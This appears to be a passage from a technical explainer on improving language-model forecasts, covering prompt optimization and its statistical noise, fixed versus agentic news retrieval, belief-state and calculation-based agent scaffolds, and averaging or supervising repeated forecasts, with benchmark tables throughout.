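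Their explanation starts with two reasons why prompts get different scores: some prompts are better, and the model's answers vary by chance. If a prompt gets a question right with probability p and the model answers it M times, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p)/M. Over K questions, the variance of the average score shrinks in proportion to 1/(K × M). A prompt that solves each of 30 questions half the time, and gets one try at each, will typically score about nine points above or below its true accuracy of 50%. A search with so few tries can't reliably detect a real gain of three points.

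Averaging over more questions reduces the noise, but it can also shrink the real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one question 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ on each question, but both average 60%. Gao and colleagues found that competition mathematics behaves somewhat like this. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with others, so the differences between prompts remain clear with a larger training set.

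The p1 method looks for the small group of training questions on which candidate prompts differ most in performance, after subtracting the part due to chance. Training on two questions from the 2024 exam raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on the 2025 exam and from 54.4% to 62.2% on the 2026 exam. Another pair of questions gave only 50.1% on the 2025 exam. For a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

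The winning prompt tells the model to write like a person thinking aloud, with doubts, dead ends and backtracking, and contains no mathematics. It probably helps because this version of Qwen3-4B does not reason at length by default. If so, a model that already does would gain less.

### Training a model to write prompts

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) also used RL to train a prompt writer, but they showed it how the answering model fails. The writer, a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, reads ten traces from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and writes one prompt for the whole benchmark. Its reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with that prompt on the ten questions from those traces.

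Like Gao and colleagues, they had trouble with questions that gave no signal about which prompts were better, and they solved it similarly. They removed training questions that the model answered correctly no more often with strong prompts than with weak ones, which cut some of the training sets by up to half.

On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, gpt-oss-20b scored 51.6% with the trained writer's prompts, 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. The trained writer also beat GEPA on Enigmata and on a set of hard reasoning problems, even though GEPA used GPT-5.6 Sol to write its revisions and picked its final prompt on a full validation set. On a planning benchmark, GEPA and Claude Opus 5 did better than the trained writer.

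The most useful check for overfitting is JustLogic, a logic benchmark that was not used to train the prompt writers. The plain prompt scored 48.4%, and the trained writers' prompts scored 53.0% to 54.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts scored 59.6%, and GEPA, which could search on JustLogic itself, reached 65.5%. The trained writers' skill carried over to a new benchmark, but searching on the benchmark itself raised the score much more.

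These results may partly reflect how little the answering model was thinking. Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and chose benchmarks on which higher effort helps a lot. One of the prompts tells the model to work through every step and never use phrases such as "I guess" and "probably". When they used the writer for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a large thinking budget, its prompts lowered the average score by 1.7 points. Raising the reasoning effort, where possible, is worth trying first.

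### Optimizing a forecasting prompt

Forecasting is hard for a prompt optimizer because each question has a single outcome, which depends heavily on luck. The difference between two prompts' Brier scores on one question typically has a standard deviation of 0.11. GEPA's first check averages over three questions, which only reduces this to about 0.06. A revision that truly improves the score by 0.01 would pass the check about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a revision that has no effect.

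Diagnosing failures one at a time is also risky because the model revising the prompt may treat a sound 50% forecast as a mistake when the event does not happen.

Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, avoided much of this noise in June 2025 by scoring forecasts against the Metaculus community's forecast instead of the outcome. The score is the Metaculus baseline score that a forecast would get on average if the community's probability were correct:

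expected score = 100 × [c × (1 + log₂ p) + (1 − c) × (1 + log₂(1 − p))]

Here c is the community's probability and p is the model's. Suppose the community gives country X a 50% chance of holding an election and the model gives it 5%. Scored on the outcome, the model would get +93 if there is no election and −332 if there is one. The expected score is −120 either way, so the optimizer can treat 5% as a poor forecast without waiting for the outcome. It can also use questions that are still open, which have no outcome to leak. The drawback is that the score rewards agreement with the crowd and penalizes a model whose forecasts are better than the crowd's.

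Wilson's optimizer started from a prompt that Metaculus used for its own forecasting bots. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity, an AI search service, research and draft 25 new prompts, and scored them on 112 questions, with news articles supplied. Gemini then altered and combined the best five to make the next 25, repeating this until there were 100 prompts. Wilson ran the top prompts on 230 other questions, where the best possible score was 38.8 and always answering 50% would score 0. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

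| Model | Original prompt | First optimized prompt | Second optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

Models that started weaker gained more. GPT-4.1-nano improved clearly, but it initially scored worse than always answering 50% would, so some of its gain may have come from making fewer extreme forecasts. GPT-4.1's gain is plausible but uncertain, since the intervals overlap. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly worse with both new prompts. Many of the other prompts also lowered scores, and did so again on the test questions.

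This result is somewhat more encouraging for prompting than the hand-written experiments, in which no forecasting prompt clearly helped. Wilson's models had news to use, and the optimizer tried more prompts. The score was also different, so a six-point gain here does not translate directly into a lower Brier score.

The two best prompts for GPT-4.1 also beat the original prompt on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, but did worse than the original on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wilson calls this pattern tentative, and five models are too few to establish it.

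Agrawal and colleagues' prompts transferred better between companies' models. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. They may have transferred better because GEPA's prompts mostly explain the task, which helps any model that can follow instructions. Wilson's best prompts mostly have the model argue for and against its forecast, and whether that helps probably depends on how the model already reasons.

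## Giving the model facts through retrieval and search

An optimizer can write lasting facts about a task into a prompt, as GEPA did with the details of an AMD chip. This doesn't work for the election question, because the answer depends on news about country X that is only a few weeks old and may soon change again. The system has to find that news when the user asks, either by a fixed procedure or by letting the model decide what to search for next.

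### Fixed retrieval

In *fixed retrieval*, the programmer decides in advance how the system will search, and the model answers with whatever comes back. The forecasting system of Chandak and colleagues works like this:

1. The researchers collect about a million news articles from 60 sources, remove duplicates and cut the articles into chunks of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.
2. An *embedding model* turns each chunk into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The stored lists form the *index*.
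3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into numbers too, and the system picks the five chunks with the most similar lists.
4. The system adds those chunks to the prompt, and the forecasting model answers.

Other systems match words instead of meanings. BM25, a standard ranking formula, ranks documents higher the more often they contain the query's words, especially the rare ones. Some systems combine both methods. In another variant, the model writes a few queries before it has seen any results, and the system runs them all at once.

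Any of these procedures can retrieve the wrong chunks because of how the question is worded. For the question about X, the most similar chunks may well be about the 2025 election, because they use the same words. A report that the smaller coalition party has left the government over the budget might not mention elections, so it could rank below the top five.

### Agentic search

In *agentic search*, the model reads the results of each query before writing the next one, and it decides when to stop. Alur and colleagues write such a process as a chain, in which q is the question, E is evidence and p is the forecast:

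- Fixed retrieval: q → E → p
- Agentic search: q → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ → p

For country X, the first results might name the party that walked out and its leader. The model can then search for whether that leader has ruled out returning to the government. Nobody could have written that second query without already knowing about the walkout.

Agentic search can follow different leads each time it runs on the same question and end with different evidence, so some runs will miss an important article. It also takes more calls to the model, which makes it slower.

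### The search engine matters as much as the loop

Alur and colleagues compared the two designs on the 498 ForecastBench questions, using OpenAI's o3. They left out their system's supervisor and final recalibration so that only the search differed. They used two unnamed commercial search services. Service A gives direct answers to questions in plain language, while service B returns web pages for AI agents to read. In the fixed version, the model wrote three queries and received all the results together.

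| Search method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Service B, fixed | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Service A, fixed | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agentic | 0.1140 |

Agentic search improved the score by 0.0034 over fixed retrieval with either service. Switching from service B to service A improved it by about 0.0042 with either method, so fixed retrieval with service A beat agentic search with service B. Alur and colleagues suggest that the pages from service B contained little relevant information for their length.

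The whole improvement, from 0.1230 to 0.1140, is only about 7%. Each step alone is small enough that luck could explain it, although agentic search did better with both services. Alur and colleagues describe the best arm as having access to Bridgewater's own news collection as well as service A. If the fixed arm did not have that collection, some of the best arm's last 0.0034 of improvement may have come from better documents.

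### Search and market prices

Some forecasting questions come from prediction markets, where the current price already reflects much of the news. Alur and colleagues ran their system on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets, with and without search, and with and without the price.

| | Without the market price | With the market price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

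Repeating the price would have scored 0.096, better than the model scored without search when it had the price in its prompt.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the lead researcher of the 38-prompt experiment, found something similar. Seeing the median forecast of a human crowd improved the accuracy of GPT-4 and Claude 2 by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and model forecasts did better still. Models given a good forecast tend to use it less well than a simple formula would.

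In Alur and colleagues' tests, the price seems to have replaced little of what search found. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, and with only 76 questions that difference means little. Alur and colleagues conclude instead that the price greatly reduces the effect of search, because the price alone moves the model 42% of the way from its no-search score to its agentic-search score.

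The best score in the table, 0.075, matches the score Alur and colleagues report for their complete system on these questions. The complete system therefore probably had the market price too, which would account for part of its lead over the market.

Combining a search-based forecast with a market price can be more accurate than using the price alone, even when the market is the better forecaster. On the harder set of 1,610 market questions, the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, where lower is better. Alur and colleagues found that the best weighted average of the two forecasts gave about a third of the weight to the system and scored 0.106. The system may have found news that traders had overlooked, or the errors in the two forecasts may have partly cancelled out.

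### Why the gain varies so much

Search helped by far the most in the live test of August 2025. On the 64 markets that had closed by the scoring date, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. A score of 0.361 is much worse than always answering 50%, and corresponds to a typical miss of about 60 percentage points. The 1,750 forecasts for open markets had no outcomes yet, so Alur and colleagues measured their squared distance from the market price instead, which was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it.

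Search improved the Brier score by 0.009 on all of ForecastBench, 0.031 on its market questions and 0.261 on live markets that had closed. Search can only supply information the model lacks, and several things affect how much it lacks.

How much search helps may depend on the type of question. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) draws its questions from four forecasting sites and five databases, including Yahoo Finance and a record of armed conflicts and protests. The database questions are generated from templates, and one asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value. A news search rarely settles a question like that, or one about next month's share price. If Alur and colleagues used the same settings in both experiments, a gain of 0.031 on 76 questions and 0.009 overall implies a gain of only about 0.005 on the other 422.

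**The age of the model's knowledge.** Alur and colleagues give two cutoffs for o3, October 2023 and May 2024. Depending on the cutoff, the ForecastBench questions, from July 2024, came two to nine months later, and the live test came 15 to 22 months later. The model's knowledge was therefore much more out of date in the live test.

News helps a forecast most just before the outcome, when events have often nearly settled it. The 64 live markets closed within about a week and a half of the forecast, while ForecastBench's database questions cover several dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

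Some markets close early because the event has happened, which can also give away answers in a test on past events. The 64 closed markets may therefore have included many events that seemed unlikely from old information, and a model without news would have given them low probabilities, so 0.361 is a poor guide to how badly the model would do on all the live markets. The gap on the open markets is much smaller but probably more typical.

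### Why earlier studies found no gain

These differences help explain why two 2024 studies found no benefit from search. Karger and colleagues tested 17 models and added news retrieval to some. According to Alur and colleagues, the best system in that study used no search, and adding a search pipeline made the forecasts worse.

In Alur and colleagues' experiment, the weakest fixed pipeline improved the score by only 0.0013. Given a typical spread between paired forecasts, a test would need more than 50,000 questions to detect a gain that small.

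The scoring also left little room for search to improve results. Many of the market questions had not yet closed, so Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on them by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. They also showed some systems a crowd forecast for these questions, which those systems could copy to score well. Search could then help mainly by finding news that would later move the crowd's forecast.

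The other study, by Schoenegger and colleagues in 2024, included GPT-4 with and without Microsoft's Bing search engine, but it had only 31 questions. By the sample-size formula used for the prompt experiments, a test of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.055 or more, well above the gains on ForecastBench. The models also answered within 48 hours of each question opening and were given a detailed background section in the prompt, so they may have started with most of the important facts.

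The null results therefore don't rule out a large benefit from good search on questions that depend on news. The 2024 models may have made poor use of what they found, but this explanation is untested. Alur and colleagues used a stronger model, and nobody has shown that agentic search would have helped GPT-4 Turbo.

### One query or many

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between a single query and a full search on newer events. Their benchmark, *FutureSim*, replays the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. It has 330 open-ended questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister. The agent searches a local archive of 7.36 million articles, with nothing from after the simulated date.

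Goel and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in four ways. Accuracy is the share of questions where the highest-probability answer was right.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One search with the question's title, the day before the answer | About half that of full agentic search |
| Full agentic search, the day before the answer | 31.2% |
| Forecasts updated day by day, with new articles arriving | 24.8% |
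| Forecasts updated day by day, with no new articles after the first day | 17.9% |

The model was the same in the first two settings and had access to the same archive, so the doubling came from letting it search repeatedly. The last two settings differed only by 244,000 new articles, about 3% of the archive. Without them, accuracy fell by seven points.

The single query also produced badly overconfident forecasts. Goel and colleagues use a *Brier skill score*, on which higher is better. A correct answer given with certainty scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and giving no forecast scores 0. Suppose a forecaster names one answer per question, always with probability p, and is right a fraction a of the time. The average score is

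2ap − p²

which is negative whenever p is more than twice a. With accuracy of about 16%, the average falls below zero once the stated probability passes 32%. The single-query forecasts had a highly negative score, so the model must have been far more confident than its record justified. A few passages on the right subject seem to have been enough to make it commit to an answer, but not enough to make the answer right.

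Searching an unchanging archive had a similar effect. The agent kept revising its forecasts without new evidence, each revision made it more confident, and its score eventually became negative.

These questions favour search because of how Goel and colleagues filtered them. They removed questions that models could answer confidently with a search limited to June 2025, so older news was rarely enough to answer the rest. They also removed questions that models still got wrong when they had full web access after the event.

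Fixed retrieval can still be much better than no retrieval. When Chandak and colleagues added their five chunks to the prompt, accuracy rose by 9% to 18%, depending on the model. To guard against leakage, they used only articles published at least a month before the answer, so a system with more recent news would probably gain more. Adding more than five chunks didn't improve accuracy further. The sixth-best match for a query probably repeats what the first five contain, whereas a new query can find different information.

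### Recognizing a change and predicting it

Search can help a model find out what has happened without helping it much to predict what will happen next. *RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities on the same events. Its questions are about changes in the share of papers on a particular topic within a field of AI research, such as speech recognition. An agent can search the titles and abstracts of papers published before a given date. In one version of each question, the change has already happened and the agent has to recognize it. In the other, the agent has to predict the change over the next six months.

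The scores below are percentages for GPT-6 Sol, averaged over three runs. The fixed search used queries written in advance from the names of the field and its topics. Guessing would score 50% on the rise-or-fall questions and 33.3% on the others.

| Question | No search | Fixed search | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this topic's share rise or fall? | 52.3 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Which of three topics gained the most? | 39.6 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
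| Will this topic's share rise or fall? | 53.1 | 51.5 | 52.7 |
| Which of three topics will gain the most? | 37.9 | 33.3 | 34.7 |

Search improved accuracy by 17 to 20 points on changes that had already happened. Without search, the model did little better than guessing, even though its training data run to April 2026 and cover most of the period. Training on the papers evidently did not give it a reliable count of them. Search did not help with future changes, and the five other models that gained on both kinds of past question got worse at predicting rises and falls.

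It may be nearly impossible to predict six-month changes in the share of papers from abstracts, which would have left little for any search to find. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues had no human forecasters for comparison.

Agentic search had no clear advantage over fixed search in this test, unlike in *FutureSim*, probably because it was already clear from these questions what to look for. For example, someone who wants to know whether papers on noisy speech have become more common can write the queries in advance. An agent is more useful when the first result shows what to search for next, as with the coalition walkout.

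### When the answer is not written anywhere

Research agents that predict the results of new experiments face a harder version of this problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose 415 small experiments. Each agent had the paper's code and a literature search tool, and it estimated the probability that each of its experiments would pass a threshold it had set. A separate agent then ran all the experiments.

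For comparison, Kanke asked fresh copies of the same model for the same forecasts, giving them only the paper and a short description of each experiment, with no search. The agents scored 0.192, which was 0.006 better than the copies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Always forecasting the average success rate would have scored 0.240. Both groups therefore had some skill, but the agents' own reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts.

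This does not test search alone, because the agents had also designed the experiments. Kanke required descriptions complete enough for another agent to carry out, which may have passed on most of what the agents had learned. The interval also does not rule out a gain of 0.009, the size of the improvement on ForecastBench, though it makes a gain as large as the one on the market questions unlikely. No document contains the result of an experiment that nobody has run, so search can find only similar cases.

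### Evidence that goes unused or does harm

A model can find the right documents and still misread them. Wu and colleagues counted the papers on each topic in an agent's context and compared the answer those counts implied with the answer the agent gave. On the rise-or-fall questions about the past, counting the papers in GPT-6 Sol's context gave the right answer 77.0% of the time, and the model's own answer was right 72.6% of the time. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, counting was right 76.2% of the time and the model 63.6%. The comparison somewhat favours counting, because the counts used the benchmark's own topic labels, which the agents could not see. Even so, for questions about quantities, it is probably better to have a program count the search results than to rely on the model's impression of them.

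Search can also make a weak model much worse. Qwen3-4B, a small model, correctly answered 48.0% of the rise-or-fall questions about the past without search and 1.9% with it. Most of the drop came from runs without a valid answer, since only 19.5% of its runs with search ended in one. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.0% to 37.0%, and about a fifth of its runs were invalid. These models could answer a short question but had trouble carrying out a series of searches. Fixed retrieval is the safer design for them because it needs only one answer from the model. Even then, a small model may ignore a passage that contains the answer, as in the study of 2,588 failures described earlier.

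Irrelevant or outdated passages can lead a stronger model to abandon a sound answer. Goel and colleagues saw this when they removed their agents' long-term notes. When a search returned weak or stale evidence, agents with notes often kept their earlier, reasonable forecast, while agents without them tended to reason afresh and move towards a plausible alternative that the evidence did not support. All three models they tested this way did worse without notes.

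An old article about country X's 2019 coalition crisis could have the same effect. Two precautions are to put the publication date next to each passage and to have the model state its forecast before it searches, so that it has an earlier estimate to return to if the search finds nothing new.

### Retrieval or the whole collection

Even with a context window of a million tokens, a system still needs to select passages from a large archive. At only 400 tokens per article, Goel and colleagues' 7.36 million articles would fill nearly 3,000 such windows. For a staff handbook or a single legal contract, the user can paste in the whole text, which avoids the risk of retrieving the wrong page.

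With a long context, the model processes all the text on every call and may overlook a passage among many others. Chandak and colleagues' models stopped improving at five chunks, which is only about 2,600 tokens. That figure comes from news questions and one embedding model, so it may be too low for tasks that combine facts from many documents. Anyone whose collection fits in the context can test both approaches on the same questions. If the whole text gives better answers, the retriever is leaving out something the model needs, and if the retrieved passages do, the extra text is making the answers worse.

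## Agent scaffolds, repeated forecasts and recalibration

Once a model can choose its own searches, the program around it can still improve the answer by organizing what the model has found so far, running the whole investigation several times and combining the results, and correcting the final number with a formula. All three methods work even if the user cannot change the model's weights.

### Keeping a written belief state

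An ordinary search agent works from a transcript of all its queries and results, so by the tenth step a report of the coalition walkout may be followed by nine other sets of results. Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster also keeps a short summary, called a *belief state*, of its current probability, its confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the open questions to look into next.

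The forecaster handles each question in a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model the question, the forecast date, its instructions and, for questions from prediction markets, the current price.
2. In a single reply, the model chooses an action, such as a web search, and writes an updated belief state with a short reason for any change.
3. The scaffold carries out the action. A search returns extracts from up to ten pages. The full pages go into files, and a cheaper model reads and summarizes the ones that the main model picks.
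4. The scaffold adds the belief state, the action and the result to the context and calls the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model submits a probability, or after ten steps.

For country X, the belief state after the first search might give a 45% probability of an early election, with low confidence. The lost budget vote and the walkout would be evidence for one, and the fact that X has had only three early elections in forty years would be evidence against. The open question might be whether the president can appoint a new government without a vote, which the agent would search for next.

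Despite the system's name, the model writes each new probability itself rather than calculating it with a formula. In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. The forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after the first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the model read about the US president's executive order and the change on Google Maps, and stayed there through seven inconclusive search steps. When the model submitted its forecast, it lowered the probability to 28%. It had no new search result, but it had combined two earlier observations, which suggested that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The site did not change the name in time.

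### What the belief state added

Murphy compared this agent with an otherwise identical one that kept its full transcript but wrote no belief state. Each model answered the 400 ForecastBench questions five times, and Murphy averaged the five forecasts without further correction. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Model | Overall, no belief state | Change with belief state (95% interval) | Market questions, no belief state | Market questions, with belief state |
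|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.00) | 80.4 | 79.8 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the market questions, where the prompt included the market price. Submitting that price as the forecast would have scored 81.5. All three models did worse than that without a belief state, so their research was making a good starting estimate worse. The two Gemini models beat the price when they had a belief state, but GPT-5.4 still did not. Having to write down a probability at every step may have kept the Gemini models from moving away from the price without a good reason.

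Murphy suggests two other explanations, that the belief state makes runs more consistent or that it leads to better search queries. The runs did become more consistent on market questions, where the typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's five forecasts fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. But averaging five runs already removes most of the error that inconsistency causes. Unless the spread was concentrated in a few questions, the extra consistency would have lowered the Brier score by only about 0.002. The score on market questions fell from 0.045 to 0.025, so the average forecast itself must have improved.

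The belief state may also work in place of the transcript. In a smaller test on 100 new questions, Murphy gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the question, its latest belief state and the latest result. The model scored 75.1, against 72.7 with the full history, and finished more of its runs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +4.4, so the shorter context may not be better, but it doesn't appear to be much worse.

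### Memory in longer tasks

How a scaffold handles memory can matter far more outside forecasting than in it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes tests of the same model in two scaffolds. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, uses the company's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

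In the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

The gap persists in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The scaffold also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard leaderboard with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained in the same way from two settings, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

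In the first of these results, the standard scaffold repeatedly discarded the model's earlier work. The adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no knowledge of the games, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right. Someone choosing between models for a long task should therefore test each one in the scaffold they will use.

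These results seem to conflict with Murphy's, where discarding old history did no clear harm. The difference is probably due to task length. Murphy's forecasts took at most ten steps, and a few sentences could hold the important facts. ARC Prize quotes notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote at frame 708 of a game, when it had many rules, positions and unfinished plans to keep track of. A coding agent's work on one program for hours is probably more like the games than the forecasts.

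### Replacing prose with a calculation

A belief state organizes the evidence but leaves the model to decide how the evidence adds up. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, consider this a weakness. Search agents often list arguments on both sides in prose and then attach a probability that does not follow from any calculation. Their scaffold, AuditForecast, makes the model work in three stages:

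1. **Base probability.** The model picks a suitable statistical model, searches for the inputs it needs and runs the calculation in code. To forecast whether a share will close above a certain price, it might use the share's recent volatility to calculate how likely a rise of that size is.
2. **Outside factors.** The model lists developments that the calculation leaves out, such as a ceasefire that has lifted the whole market. It drops any factor that the base probability already reflects, and merges or drops factors that have the same underlying cause.
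3. **Update.** The model gives each factor a multiplier, above 1 if it makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely. The scaffold multiplies the odds by all of them.

The *odds* of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. With base probability p₀ and multipliers m₁, m₂ and so on, the calculation is

odds = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × m₁ × m₂ × …

and the final probability is odds / (1 + odds). If the base probability is 30%, the odds are 0.43. A multiplier of 1.5 for the ceasefire and 0.9 for a weak report from a competitor bring them to 0.58, which is a probability of 37%.

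Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an ordinary search agent on live questions that closed in April and May 2026. There were 831 questions for the two GPT models and 709 for Gemini 3 Flash. Most came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Market | Ordinary search agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
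| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

AuditForecast also did better with all three models on a third set of questions, many of them about whether a share or cryptocurrency will pass a given price. This is good evidence that the scaffold as a whole works on questions like these.

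Much of the gain probably comes from the statistical calculation. On 369 Polymarket questions about thresholds of this kind, GPT-5.4's base probability alone scored 0.098, and the outside factors improved it only to 0.094. On Polymarket's sports questions, where a suitable statistical model is harder to find, the whole scaffold improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.002. The question about country X is more like the sports questions, since there is little to calculate beyond how often X has voted early.

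The evidence for the individual parts is much weaker, because Cao and colleagues tested them on only 37 events. The full scaffold scored 0.076, while versions that left out either check on the factors, or let the model combine the factors in prose, scored between 0.081 and 0.083. These differences of 0.005 to 0.007 are too small to detect reliably with 37 questions. With a typical standard deviation of 0.11 between paired forecasts, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 0.05. Even if these versions agreed much more closely than two different prompts do, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the limit would be about 0.02.

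Murphy tried a stricter form of the same idea, and it did worse than letting the model judge for itself. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical they would be if it were not. A formula turned the two ratings into an update:

change in log-odds = α × ln( (rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5) )

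The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The factor α is below 1 because successive searches often return the same news, which would otherwise count several times. Suppose the report of the walkout gets an 8 if an early election is coming and a 4 if not. With α at 0.35, the best value for the strongest version, the report raises a forecast of 50% only to 56%.

On 80 questions, this version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, against 70.4 for the belief state on the same evidence and 63.1 for the starting estimate. The formula did worse than the belief state even though Murphy had chosen α on those same 80 questions, which gave the formula an advantage.

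The quality of the multipliers could explain why the two results differ. In AuditForecast, the model sets a few multipliers after a full investigation and removes overlapping ones first. In Murphy's test, a smaller model rated every batch of search results separately. Multipliers are hard to get right even in AuditForecast. When Cao and colleagues had a language model compare GPT-5.4's multipliers for share prices with what later happened, it judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Most of the errors in size were overstatements.

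### Why averaging helps

A simpler way to improve a forecast is to make it several times and take the average. The test for unstable answers used the fact that this improves the Brier score by exactly the variance of the forecasts. To see why, let p̄ be the average of several runs and o the outcome. The error of run k has two parts, the error of the average and the run's own deviation from the average:

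p_k − o = (p̄ − o) + (p_k − p̄)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the runs makes the cross terms cancel, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. That leaves the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the runs. Since the variance can't be negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the runs, whatever the outcome.

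The average can still be worse than the best run. In the WorldAtlas example, the five runs averaged 57%, which scored 0.32, while the run that ended at 28% scored 0.08, but nobody could have known in advance which run to trust.

Alur and colleagues measured the gain from averaging repeated forecasts on the 498 ForecastBench questions. A single forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. The median of the ten and a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts both scored within 0.0002 of the plain mean.

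These two scores also let us estimate how much additional runs would help. If the runs are independent, the part of the score that comes from random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/K for K runs, so two runs achieve half of the possible gain, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. Here the score would level off at about 0.1135, so going beyond ten runs would improve it by at most 0.0005. On Alur and colleagues' 1,610 market questions, the score likewise fell steeply from one run to five and only a little more by fifteen.

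The total gain is small, about 4%, because averaging only removes errors that differ between runs. If all ten runs miss the article about the coalition talks, averaging them won't correct the error. A scaffold that makes runs more consistent also leaves less error for averaging to remove. With the belief state, the variance between Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts on market questions fell by about 90%.

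If a scaffold records a failed run as 50%, it pulls a confident average towards the middle. For example, if four runs give 95% and one fails, the mean is 86%. Murphy often averages the log-odds instead, which gives 91% here, but leaving out the failed run is simpler.

### Supervisors

An average gives careful and careless runs the same weight. One alternative is to have a supervisor model read and evaluate all the forecasts. Alur and colleagues tested three versions on the same questions, giving each version ten forecasts.

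| How the ten forecasts are combined | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| A model picks the one it thinks best | 0.1191 |
| A model reads them all and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| A model searches to settle the disagreements | 0.1125 |

The two supervisors that only read the forecasts did worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues looked at the reasoning and found that the models gave too much weight to outliers. An unusual forecast often comes with a striking argument, and the supervisor has no new information to check it against.

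The supervisor that beat the mean can look up a disputed point, such as how often similar events have happened. It then writes a revised forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The scaffold uses the revision only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean. This limits the damage a bad supervisor can do.

The evidence for this design is thin, though. Its lead over the mean is only 0.0015, and that lead seems to vanish once a formula corrects the final number, because the corrected mean and the complete system, which included the supervisor, both scored 0.1076.

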